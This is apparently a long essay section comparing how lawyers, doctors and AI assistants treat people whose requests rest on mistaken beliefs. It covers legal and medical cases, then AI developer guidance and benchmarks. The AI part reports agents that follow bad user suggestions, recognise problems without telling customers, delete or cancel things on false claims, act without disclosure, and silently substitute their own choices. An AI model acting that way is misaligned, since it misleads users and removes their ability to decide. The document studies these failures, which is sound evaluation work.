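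The benefit of a delay depends on whether the warning works. Suppose one in five delayed payments of £10,000 is going to a fraudster, and waiting costs each of the other customers £50. If half the victims believe the warning and cancel, the average benefit per delayed payment is 0.2 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £1,000, against an average cost of 0.8 × £50 = £40. The delay would break even if only one victim in fifty believed the warning and cancelled. But for customers like the Philipps, who ignored the detective twice, a few extra days might have achieved nothing unless somebody visited again during that time.

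## How lawyers and doctors handle clients and patients who are mistaken

People pay lawyers and doctors partly for what they know, so a client's or patient's mistake is often about something the professional is there to explain.

Each American state sets rules of conduct for its lawyers, and most adapt them from the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body. Rule 1.2(a), which appears in the ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), lets clients decide the objectives of a case and requires lawyers to consult them about the means. It also says that a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter". New Hampshire omitted that sentence from its version, but the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* explains that many other decisions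 can bind a lawyer too.

Two other rules cover what lawyers must tell clients. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and to explain matters well enough that clients can make informed decisions. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. A comment on Rule 2.1 says that lawyers don't usually have to volunteer advice, but may have to if they know a client's plan is likely to have seriously bad legal consequences.

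### A settlement accepted by mistake

In an invented case, Helen broke her hip in a car crash, and the other driver's insurer has offered her $40,000. She writes to her lawyer, "Take the offer. I had two years to sue, and they ran out last month." The limit in her state is three years, so she has eleven months left.

Under Rule 1.2(a) alone, the lawyer would accept the offer. But Helen can't make an informed decision while she thinks she has lost the right to sue, so Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to correct her first. If she still wants to settle after that, the lawyer has to accept the offer.

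She might well want to settle. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning $120,000 at trial, the lawyer keeps a third of whatever she recovers, and she has to pay $10,000 in expenses whether she wins or loses. Settling would leave her with about $26,700. A trial would leave her with 0.6 × $80,000 − $10,000 = $38,000 on average, but she would have a 40% chance of losing $10,000. Someone with rent to pay could sensibly prefer the certain money.

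Once Helen knows the truth, she can also ask for more, an option she hadn't considered. An insurer facing a possible lawsuit has a reason to raise its offer. A lawyer who turned down the $40,000 without telling Helen, because she "would have wanted" a trial, might never learn that she would have been happy with $60,000.

The lawyer also has a reason to keep quiet. If Helen settles today, the lawyer earns about $13,300 for almost no further work. A trial would bring in $24,000 on average, but if it takes another 300 hours, the extra money comes to about $36 an hour. Helen's lawyer therefore has a motive to obey her, unlike the travel agent, whose commission gave him a motive to override Ana's request. A rule that lawyers should simply do what clients say would not protect Helen from her lawyer's self-interest.

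If the offer expires at five o'clock and Helen is in surgery, the lawyer can ask the insurer for another day, which is probably "impliedly authorized" under Rule 1.2(a). If the insurer refuses, the lawyer, unlike Ana's assistant, can't keep Helen's options open by doing nothing, because the offer will lapse. Still, a lapsed offer is usually less final than a signed settlement, since Helen has eleven months to sue or negotiate.

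### Overriding a client's wants but not their values

In *Paternalism and the Legal Profession*, Luban (1981) would sometimes let a lawyer go further than the rules allow. He distinguishes among a client's wants, values and interests. Values are the reasons a person most closely identifies with, and interests are the general means to almost any end, such as money, health and freedom. Luban thinks protecting a client's interests can justify overriding a mere want, but not a value. If Helen wants to settle because she is sick of paperwork, that is probably a want. If she wants to because her religion requires her to forgive the other driver, that is a value, and the lawyer should respect it even though it will cost her money.

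This distinction gives lawyers a reason not to treat every financially unwise decision as a mistake. But a lawyer can't tell from Helen's email whether one of her values is at stake, and people easily mistake an unfamiliar value for a whim. The lawyer would have to ask her and explain why, so she would learn about the time limit anyway, and there may then be nothing left to override.

Luban's argument matters more when a client knows the facts and is acting on impulse. For example, a man who has just spent his first night in jail may want to plead guilty to get it over with. But the Model Rules leave the plea to the client too, so a lawyer who overrode him would need a justification from outside the rules.

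Strauss, a professor at Loyola Law School, wants to give clients more control. She points out that doctors traditionally told patients little about their illness or possible treatments, and that lawyers helped change this from the 1950s onward. She argues that lawyers should apply the same model of informed consent to their own clients. On her view, the lawyer should explain the time limit and the risks of a trial and then leave the choice to Helen, whatever kind of reason she has.

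### Wills that rest on a mistake

Lawyers who draft wills have to be especially careful, because people tend to discover the mistakes after the client has died. *Gifford v. Dyer*, which the Rhode Island Supreme Court decided in 1852, concerned the will of Abigail Irish. She hadn't heard from her only child, Robin Gifford, for ten years, and all the neighbors thought he was dead. Her will gave small sums to his children and divided the rest between her brother-in-law and two nephews. Robin was alive, and he contested the will after she died.

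In *Gifford v. Dyer*, the man who drew up a woman's will testified that she would have made the same one had she known the truth, according to Casebriefsco's student summary. The court agreed. On this evidence, her false belief wasn't a grounding belief, because correcting it would not have changed her will.

The court added that Robin would have lost even if it had been a mistake. To undo a gift, the will itself must show both the mistake and what the person would have wanted without it. The court mentioned an English case in which someone revoked a gift in the mistaken belief that the recipient had died. The revocation was void because the document itself gave that reason. Requiring written evidence is sensible when the only person who could confirm what she would have wanted, had she known the truth, is dead and everyone else stands to gain or lose money. It also means that a mistake the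 client never mentions will usually stand.

In *Leak-Gilbert v. Fahle* (2002), the Oklahoma Supreme Court considered how hard a lawyer drafting a will must look for heirs the client hasn't mentioned. Edward Leak, a widower, asked the lawyer Pauline Fahle to update his will. She said he told her that his only heirs were the three children of a son who had died. The will left one of them, a grandson, a dollar and split most of the estate between the two granddaughters. After Leak died, four more grandchildren turned up, the children of another dead son. Under Oklahoma law, descendants left out of a will receive what they would have received without one, unless the omission seems intentional. The probate court therefore divided the estate among the grandchildren as if Leak had made no will.

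The granddaughters sued Fahle, arguing that she could have found the others by searching old files stored in her office building. The court held that a drafter must ask about heirs and explain who counts as one and why it matters to include them all. But a drafter doesn't have to investigate the client's family independently unless the client asks, because that would expand the job "beyond reasonable limits". The parties disputed whether Leak had told Fahle about everyone, so the mistake may have been Fahle's.

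English solicitors were held liable for failing to advise a client about a legal obstacle to her wishes. Estates Gazette's *Carr-Glynn v Frearsons (a firm)* describes a woman whose will left her niece her share of a house in Hampshire. She owned the house with the niece's brother as a joint tenant, so he would automatically get her share when she died unless she first ended the joint tenancy. The solicitors didn't advise her to end it, and the gift failed. In 1998, according to *Carr-Glynn v Frearsons (a Firm)*, a summary of the appeal, the court held that the niece had a remedy against the solicitors because they had a duty to take care to give effect to the client's intentions.

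These decisions suggest a reasonable division of labor. Clients are mainly responsible for the facts of their own lives, such as how many grandchildren they have, though lawyers have to ask the right questions about those facts. Lawyers are responsible for clients' mistakes about the law. Helen's mistake about the time limit is a legal one, so her lawyer should have caught it even if she had never mentioned it.

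### What a patient would want to know

Courts used to judge a doctor's explanations mainly by what other doctors customarily told their patients. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). William Spence had operated on Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, Canterbury was partly paralyzed. Spence said that mentioning such a risk might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. Many American states adopted this standard, though many others still go by what doctors customarily disclose.

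The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician didn't mention this risk, partly because she thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left severely disabled. Under the court's rule, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

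Both doctors expected the truth to change patients' minds and treated this as a reason not to tell them. It is a much better reason to tell them, as it was in the Brooklyn experiment with cancer cells. A doctor can't mention every fact, so the doctor has to predict what an informed patient would care about. Under these rules, the doctor uses that prediction to choose what to say and leaves the decision to the patient.

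Courts also have to make such predictions after something has gone wrong, because patients can't win damages for a doctor's silence if they would have agreed to the treatment anyway. In *Canterbury*, the court distrusted patients' own answers, which they give with hindsight, and asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. In *Montgomery*, the court asked what Montgomery herself would have done and concluded that she would have had a caesarean. The *Canterbury* test is easier to apply fairly, but a patient with unusual priorities could lose under it even if she would have refused the treatment.

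In both countries, doctors may withhold information in the rare cases where hearing it would seriously damage a patient's health, and patients can decline to hear it.

### Whether beliefs have to be rational

Patients may not believe the facts they are told. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that informing patients is therefore not enough. Information matters because it helps people hold true beliefs about their choices, but they need to think rationally to form those beliefs from it. So doctors who care about autonomy should also help patients think more rationally. In Savulescu and Momeyer's view, the choice itself doesn't have to be rational, so a patient may prefer a riskier treatment for no good reason, as long as the beliefs behind the choice are rational.

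Their example is Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids consuming blood. They think this belief is irrational because it doesn't respond to evidence about the Bible's history and context. They also think it is inconsistent with the Witnesses' other beliefs, since Christians symbolically drink the blood of Jesus at communion.

Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, answers that Witnesses are not being inconsistent, because they regard the wine only as a symbol. He doubts that any evidence could change their minds about blood except evidence "from the afterlife or from God himself". He also thinks people can rationally rely on religious authorities they trust, just as they rely on experts. If patients had to test all their beliefs against opposing views, most people, religious or not, would not count as autonomous. Holding every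 patient to a standard of rationality would probably impose the dominant culture's beliefs on everyone else.

Bock's point about evidence partly supports Savulescu and Momeyer, who complain that ordinary evidence can't change the belief. But it also shows how this belief differs from Helen's, since her lawyer can look up the time limit and a doctor has nothing comparable to show a Witness about God's wishes. Bock concedes that he would seriously doubt the rationality of any group that stopped its members from discussing their beliefs with outsiders, as one critic says the Witnesses do. He replies that some Witnesses have defended the doctrine in academic journals.

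A Jehovah's Witness can also be wrong about something a doctor can check. According to an article Bock quotes, each Witness must decide individually whether to accept albumin, a protein from blood. Suppose a patient refuses albumin only because she thinks her church forbids it. A doctor could show her the article and suggest she ask someone in her congregation, without questioning her faith.

Taylor thinks false beliefs threaten consent, not autonomy. He would therefore reject the first step of Savulescu and Momeyer's argument, but his view would still give doctors a reason to correct a mistaken patient.

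### A refusal based on bad information

Under English law, adults who are capable of deciding may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", as Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal's *Re T (adult: refusal of medical treatment)* (1992). But a refusal can be invalid if it rests on a false assumption.

Miss T was about 20 years old and 34 weeks pregnant when she went into the hospital with pneumonia, a few days after a car accident. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined. After spending time alone with her mother, she told a nurse "out of the blue" that she didn't want a blood transfusion. She repeated this before a caesarean and asked a doctor whether the hospital could use alternatives such as sugar solutions. He said it could, though they carried oxygen less well, and that transfusions were rarely necessary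 after a caesarean. She signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained.

The baby was stillborn, and Miss T became critically ill and lost consciousness. There was no adequate substitute for blood. Her father and her boyfriend went to court. The trial judge, Ward, found that she had been capable of refusing blood but that her refusal didn't cover this emergency. The staff had reassured and misinformed her, and her father had no doubt that she would "take blood rather than die". The Court of Appeal upheld the decision to let the hospital give her blood. Lord Donaldson also thought there was plenty of evidence that illness, drugs and her mother's influence had left her unable to make a binding decision.

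In his guidance for later cases, Lord Donaldson imagines one patient who refuses blood "so long as there is an effective alternative" and another who refuses it "as there is an effective alternative". In *The Institutes of Justinian*, the difference between "if" and "because" could decide who got a legacy. Lord Donaldson treats the two refusals alike, and both cease to have effect if no alternative exists. By that reasoning, a false reason can work like an unstated condition. Ana's assistant would need her false reason to work that way in order to say that her request no longer stood.

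It wouldn't follow that the assistant could do what she would have wanted instead. Lord Donaldson said doctors may not conclude that an unconscious patient would have reversed a refusal in the new situation, since this would "simply … deny his right of decision". They may only consider what the patient meant the refusal to cover and what he assumed when he made it. If the refusal doesn't cover the new situation, or the assumption behind it proves false, the patient has made no decision, and the doctors must act in his best interests.

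The distinction is important but can be hard to apply. Ward used the father's prediction that Miss T would accept blood to decide what she had meant by refusing it, but the same prediction could also have been evidence that she would have changed her mind. Her question about sugar solutions is safer evidence, because she asked it herself before anyone had a reason to interpret her words.

Lord Donaldson also said that a patient's consent or refusal may not stand if a doctor misinforms the patient, even innocently, or withholds something the patient asks about. If the doctor only fails to volunteer a fact, the decision normally stands, though the patient may be able to sue for negligence. This leaves some doubt about decisions that rest on a false belief that nobody caused and the patient never mentions. Doctors can avoid much of this trouble by raising the subject. *Guidelines from the expert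 advisory committee on the Safety of Blood, Tissues and Organs*, which cover consent to transfusion in the UK, tell staff to consider whether there are reasonable alternatives and how their risks and benefits compare, which is what Miss T needed to know.

A bizarre belief can also make a patient incapable of deciding. In *NHS Trust v T (adult patient: refusal of medical treatment)*, a 2004 case, a woman who harmed herself refused transfusions, knowing that she might die, because she believed her blood was evil and would contaminate any healthy blood she received. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes a "thin view" of understanding, which only requires patients to grasp certain separate facts. She may have understood enough by that standard, but the judge held that she couldn't use and weigh those facts in reaching a decision. Jehovah's Witnesses also refuse blood because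 of a belief that most doctors reject, so courts have to distinguish faith from delusion without deciding which religions are true.

### Patients nobody can ask

When a patient can't be consulted, somebody else has to decide, either by trying to make the decision the patient would have made (*substituted judgment*) or by choosing what is best for the patient (*best interests*). American law generally prefers substituted judgment and falls back on best interests when nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes. States can require strong proof of those wishes. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of an unconscious woman's wishes before her parents could have her feeding tube removed.

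England and Wales use the best interests standard. But the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so this standard often gives the same answer as substituted judgment. Either would have allowed Miss T's transfusion if her father was right about her. They can differ for an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who has left no refusal. If her family is sure that she would refuse blood, substituted judgment points toward withholding it. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson said only that a doctor treating such a patient should avoid or postpone a transfusion for as long as possible.

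Substituted judgment comes closer to respecting the patient, but only if the patient's wishes are predicted correctly, and relatives often predict them badly. Surgeons have a similar problem. *Ethics in the operating room* reports that patients don't always state their wishes about receiving blood clearly, so surgeons have to judge how well they know those wishes.

The 2005 Act also changed how doctors should treat a patient's advance refusal of treatment. The refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which the patient didn't anticipate and which would have affected the decision. Doctors therefore now have to ask something like what the patient would have wanted if better informed. The answer can cancel the refusal, but it doesn't by itself authorize a particular treatment, which still has to be in the patient's best interests.

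### When telling the person doesn't work

Lawyers and doctors must both first explain. What they do next depends on whether the person insists or is unable to decide. The table compares them with an English bank carrying out a payment.

| Situation | American lawyer | Doctor | English bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person hears the truth and insists | Follows a decision to settle, or in some cases withdraws | Accepts a refusal, but needn't give a treatment they consider inappropriate | Usually pays, unless the contract lets it refuse |
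| The person may be unable to decide | May take protective steps, such as seeking a guardian | Assesses capacity, and goes to court if there is serious doubt | May have to make inquiries |

A patient's refusal binds a doctor more than a request does. A surgeon can't operate on a competent adult who refuses an operation in the mistaken belief that it is useless, but can decline to perform a useless operation on someone who wrongly believes it will help. Helen's lawyer is in between, since the lawyer can't reject the offer against her wishes but may be able to leave the case.

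Lawyers and doctors owe more than a bank partly because of what people hire them to do. In *Philipp v Barclays*, the bank's job was to make payments, and its customer hadn't asked it whether they were wise. Helen hired her lawyer partly to tell her how long she had to sue. The law also restricts who may practice law or medicine, and ordinary people have trouble checking what these professionals tell them. If her lawyer says nothing, Helen may reasonably assume she is right.

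The difference is smaller outside a professional's field. Suppose Helen settles and asks her lawyer to send $5,000 of the money to her brother because she thinks he has lost his job. The lawyer doesn't have to check whether he has, just as Fahle didn't have to investigate Leak's family. But if the lawyer happens to know that the brother is still working, the lawyer should tell Helen before sending the money, as any other agent should.

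## What AI assistants are told to do, and what they do, when the user is mistaken

Lawyers and doctors answer to professional rules and to courts, but an AI assistant's conduct depends mostly on how its developer trains it. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published the Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. Both documents describe at length how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

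### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

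Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. A user who asks it to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but doesn't have to fix them. By the same reasoning, it should tell Ana about the conference and let her decide what to do about the room.

If Claude disagrees with how the user wants to fix a bug, it can say so, but it should then try to fix it the user's way. Askell and colleagues base this on people's right to make decisions about their own lives. A hotel booking is clearly such a decision, so Claude should cancel Ana's room if she still wants it to after hearing the truth.

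Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants "beyond what is reasonable". This counts against ordering a different plaque for Tomas, because any guess about what he would want is unreliable. It counts less clearly against keeping Ana's room, since one can reasonably guess that someone attending a conference wants somewhere to sleep. In the constitution's section on honesty, they also ask Claude to volunteer information that it reasonably thinks the user would want, which is a better reason not to keep the room without telling her.

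The constitution therefore comes closest to disclosure, but it gives less guidance on clear requests that rest on a false belief. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and Ana's isn't. None of its main examples of helpfulness involves a user whose reason for asking is false. Askell and colleagues also don't specify how sure Claude must be about a user's goal before acting on it, because they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules.

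Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses. In one example, an airline tells Claude not to talk about the weather, and Claude should tell customers who bring it up that it can't discuss that topic. Bromwich and Millum proposed something similar for confidential facts. But if a travel agency told Claude not to discuss events, such a reply would help Ana only if she asked about the conference, which she may not do because she thinks she already knows where it is.

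### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document. It also wants its models to help people make their own decisions.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* summarizes OpenAI's reasoning that models that apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that models that secretly decide what users really want are paternalistic. OpenAI therefore tells its models never to treat their prediction of what a user wants as the user's decision. Groll made much the same point about the doctor who treated her patient's will as evidence of what was good for him.

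The models may still use predictions about what a user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers. The model can take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it says so and lets the user correct the assumption.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that a model should check with users when it expects they "might not endorse their request on reflection". That covers Ana's case better than a rule about ambiguity does, because her words are clear and she would probably withdraw the request if she knew the truth.

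Clubic describes a harder case, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. Under OpenAI's approach, the model should ask once, because of the earlier instruction, whether he wants to make an exception, and treat his answer as final. The intern who wanted to hold Mr. R. to his earlier views would have refused to order the fondant. If the user orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all.

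Under two September 2025 rules listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), models that can take actions should act only within limits the user has agreed to, and should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. These rules favor leaving Ana's room alone until she answers. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version lets users explicitly override the rule on side effects, so Ana could presumably tell the model to cancel things without checking.

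The Model Spec also comes closest to telling users about the mistake and letting them decide, and it is more direct than the constitution in rejecting silent changes to their request. OpenAI's guidance is less clear when a user would rather keep a false belief. OpenAI says an August 2026 update clarified how to handle "false or unsupported premises", but the release notes don't explain the rule. An October 2025 update told models to acknowledge the feelings of users with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs. It was about people showing signs of distress, delusions or mania, whereas Irene is just fond of a story about her grandfather.

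Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the decision is hard. The fondant seems a fair example, since asking about it takes the user a few seconds and does him no harm.

### Bad advice attached to a reasonable task

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond when users ask for something reasonable but suggest a bad way to do it. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, used six existing benchmarks covering customer service (τ²-bench), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro), command-line work (Terminal-Bench), online tools (MCP-Atlas) and expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

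They added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, such as "I think you need to update sshd_config". For most benchmarks, an AI model wrote the suggestion after seeing the correct solution. For customer service, experts designed the false beliefs. The researchers didn't change how they scored the tasks, so they could measure the effect of the bad advice as a relative change:

*(score with the suggestion − original score) ÷ original score*

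Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, completed 67.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks without the misleading suggestions and 36.0% with them, a relative drop of almost 47%. The table shows the relative change for all five models.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | −11.2% | −22.7% | −26.5% | −37.2% | −25.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.5% | −9.2% | −10.9% |
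| SWE-bench Pro | −16.2% | −16.5% | +2.4% | −20.3% | −30.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | −9.1% | −24.2% | −20.0% | −34.4% | −46.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −8.7% | −15.9% | −6.3% | −11.6% | −11.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | −6.0% | −20.6% | −17.8% | −18.0% | −26.2% |

These drops are bad on almost any view of what a helper should do. The users only suggested a method, so an agent could ignore the suggestion and still do what they asked. The users were also mistaken about how to reach their goal, and the three answers differ least on mistakes of that kind.

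The scoring comes closest to rewarding what the person would want if correctly informed, because an agent gets credit for reaching the user's original goal. Outside customer service, the agent gets the same credit whether or not it explains why the suggestion was wrong.

Wu and colleagues also used an AI judge to classify why agents went along with bad suggestions. In 54% to 89% of these cases, depending on the model, the agent accepted the suggestion as true without evaluating it. It appealed to the user's authority in only 2% to 10%. So the agents rarely went along because they thought the decision belonged to the user, and the argument for doing what was said because the user owns the decision wouldn't excuse them.

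Agents can sometimes recover from bad advice if they can test their work. Some agents were told always to follow the misleading suggestions on SWE-bench Verified, and they still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, because running the software's tests showed them that something was wrong. Ana's assistant wouldn't get such feedback from the hotel.

A general warning about misguided suggestions helped on most benchmarks but not all. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop on Terminal-Bench from 46.7% to 18.3%, but the model's drop on SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 11%. Identifying the exact suggestion that was wrong worked much better, but it isn't practical, because someone who already knew what the user was wrong about could just tell the user.

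### Noticing the problem but not telling the user

The customer-service tasks also show what agents tell people. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, shop or phone company who believes, for instance, that upgrading to business class will solve their problem. Researchers can compare the agent's private reasoning with what it tells the customer.

On average, the agents recognized a problem, either the flaw or a company policy that ruled out what the customer wanted, in about 92% of conversations. But the three Gemini models didn't express any disagreement to the customer in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they recognized a problem. If each of them recognized problems at the average rate, that is roughly 21% to 31% of all its conversations.

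These figures come from an AI judge, and they don't show what the agent did after keeping quiet. If it followed the bad suggestion, it acted like an assistant that cancels Ana's room without mentioning the conference. If it ignored the suggestion and solved the problem another way, it did something like silent substitution.

The simulated customers were unusually easy to correct, because the researchers told them to accept the agent's guidance as soon as it pushed back. In a harder version, customers insisted on the bad suggestion until the agent explained why it wouldn't help. Across three Gemini models and three industries, the drop grew in seven of the nine comparisons, but only by one to five percentage points, so most of it occurred even with agreeable customers.

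Telling agents to expect insistence and defend their reasoning made a bigger difference. With insistent airline customers, the drop shrank from 52–53% to between 16% and 29%. The share of conversations in which an agent recognized the problem but didn't tell the customer fell to 8–10%. Evidently the models could explain their reasoning more often than they did by default.

In one conversation, an agent correctly told an airline customer that it couldn't refund a flight he had already taken. The customer asked whether it was calling him a liar and demanded a supervisor, and the agent transferred him to a human. Wu and colleagues describe this as surrender, but a customer who has heard the truth can still reasonably ask for a supervisor.

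### "Delete the folder, it is empty"

Zhao and colleagues tested requests much closer to Ana's. In one, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. In another, a user asks the agent to deactivate an employee's account and says she isn't assigned to any project, but she is.

In these 16 tasks, the action was irreversible and the user couldn't answer questions, so by the researchers' standard an agent should never act on a false claim. The table shows how often agents did, averaged across 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the claim was true. The record these agents used showed the number of items but didn't list them.

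| The user's message | Acts when the folder is empty | Acts when it contains one item |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to delete the folder and says it is empty | 95% | 28% |
| Asks to delete the folder | 83% | 67% |

When users stated their false belief, the agents were much less likely to act on it. The agents opened the folder's contents roughly three times as often, and Zhao and colleagues think they treated the claim as something to check against the record. This suggests that people benefit from giving their reasons, though they aren't obliged to, because a reason gives an assistant more to compare with the facts.

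The 67% isn't an error rate, because someone who asks an agent to delete a folder without saying that it is empty may know what is in it. The 28% is more clearly an error rate, because in those cases the user has said something false that bears directly on the request.

These agents also usually did as they were asked when the user was right. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to delete a folder they say is empty, and 20 of them are wrong. At these rates, the agents would delete about 6 of the 20 folders that weren't empty and hold back on 49 of the 980 that were. Holding back on those 49 seems acceptable when the deletion is permanent, but it would be annoying if the user could restore the folder with one click.

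The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the folder's contents in most runs and never acted on a false claim. The problem may therefore be disappearing when the record that the agent is about to change contradicts the claim.

Ana's mistake is harder to catch, because the hotel booking contains nothing to contradict it. In a second set of tasks, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight reservation and said there was only one, but the search displayed one matching reservation and gave a total of two. Stating the false claim made the 18 earlier agents *more* likely to act, raising the rate from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim about the record they are about to change but trust a claim about anything else unless they can see the evidence.

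If that is right, an earlier agent might well have taken Ana's word about the conference. The newest models never acted when the search reported two reservations, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when it returned one and gave no sign of another. They were careful when they saw a sign of a problem, but Ana's assistant might not see one unless it had already read the conference website.

When Zhao and colleagues told earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorized, the share of runs in which the agents acted despite a report of two reservations fell from 54% to 9%. But the agents also became less willing to act when there was only one reservation and nothing was wrong.

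### Acting first and telling the user afterward

Ana's assistant would often do best to choose whichever action she can reverse and tell her immediately. In one test of whether agents do this, Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents and gave them a tool to undo it. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted when the search reported a second reservation, 11 told the user about it in no more than half of the runs in which they acted, so they usually didn't give the user a chance to ask them to undo the action.

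Asking doesn't always help either. In a simulated shop, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request. Two of the newest models made 14 changes after raising a question about which account was right. Ten of those changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the account, and none followed one that did. Similarly, an assistant that asks Ana "Are you sure?" would learn just as little if she said yes.

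### Going along without saying so

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents a small project in which the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. He counted how often the agents went along without mentioning the contradiction.

Each agent gave six such replies. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along silently, while Codex always did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all six replies when it ran in the program OpenCode, but in only three when it ran in Google's Gemini CLI. Six replies are too few to give precise rates, but a difference between none and all six is probably not due to chance. The Gemini result suggests that the software around a model can affect whether users hear about their mistakes.

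This test assumes that agents should disclose the contradiction, but not that they should refuse the request. An agent that did what the user wanted and mentioned the contradiction would not count as going along silently. The test is therefore compatible with doing what was said, at least for people who think an obedient agent should also be honest.

Parikh's other tests suggest that models also respond to how confident a user sounds. He asked 45 models to choose between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Newer models tended to resist when the user ended with "right?", but all 45 agreed more often when the user ended with "maybe?" than when the question was neutral. These questions had no correct answer, so no user was mistaken. But it would be unfortunate if "maybe?" also made an assistant more likely to agree with a user who says "I think the conference moved,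 maybe?", because that user is inviting a correction.

In another of his studies, simulated users put pressure on models in several ways, including insisting contemptuously that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. Only some of the scenes involved false beliefs, so the figures are better evidence about social pressure than about mistaken requests.

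HumanAgencyBench (2025), by Sturgeon and colleagues, is one of two earlier benchmarks that cover related behavior. It uses language models to generate user messages and to score the replies on six kinds of support for human agency. These include correcting misinformation, asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user, so the scoring assumes that the right response is something close to disclosure. HumanAgencyBench found low to moderate support overall, which varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. A model that corrects Ana's belief might therefore still push her toward going to Lisbon.

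MIRAGE-Bench (2025) tests whether an agent's actions are unfaithful to its instructions, to what it has already done or to what it can observe. Instructions and observations can conflict. If Ana's assistant had read the conference website, cancelling her room would be faithful to her instruction but not to what the assistant had observed. The benchmark is about agents that invent or misread information, so it isn't designed to settle which should take priority.

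### How the tests would score Ana's assistant

The table applies the scoring rules of three of these tests to Ana's request, assuming that the assistant has read the conference website and that her goal is to attend.

| What the assistant does | Wu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels and says nothing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keeps the room and says nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
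| Keeps the room and tells her | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cancels, then tells her in time to undo it | Fails, unless it gets the room back | Passes by their standard | Passes |

An assistant that keeps the room without telling Ana would pass all three tests. It reaches the goal that Wu and colleagues would score, avoids the action that Zhao and colleagues penalize, and doesn't go along with the false claim that Parikh asks about. None of the three scoring rules distinguishes it from an assistant that keeps the room and tells her, although OpenAI calls secretly deciding for users paternalistic.

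Developers who train models to do well on these tests could therefore encourage silent substitution without noticing. Zhao and colleagues quote an agent that stopped and told the user that an employee was assigned to one project, not zero, but their main measure would have given the same result if the agent had stopped without telling the user anything. To detect silent substitution, researchers would need to record whether the agent acted, what it did instead, and whether it told the user about both.

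They would also have to include users who would still want what they asked for. In XYEval, the original goal is always the right one, so an agent never loses points for assuming that a mistaken user wants to reach it. If Ana dreaded the conference in one of every five simulations, an assistant that always kept the room without telling her would be wrong 20% of the time, while one that asked would find out what she wanted.

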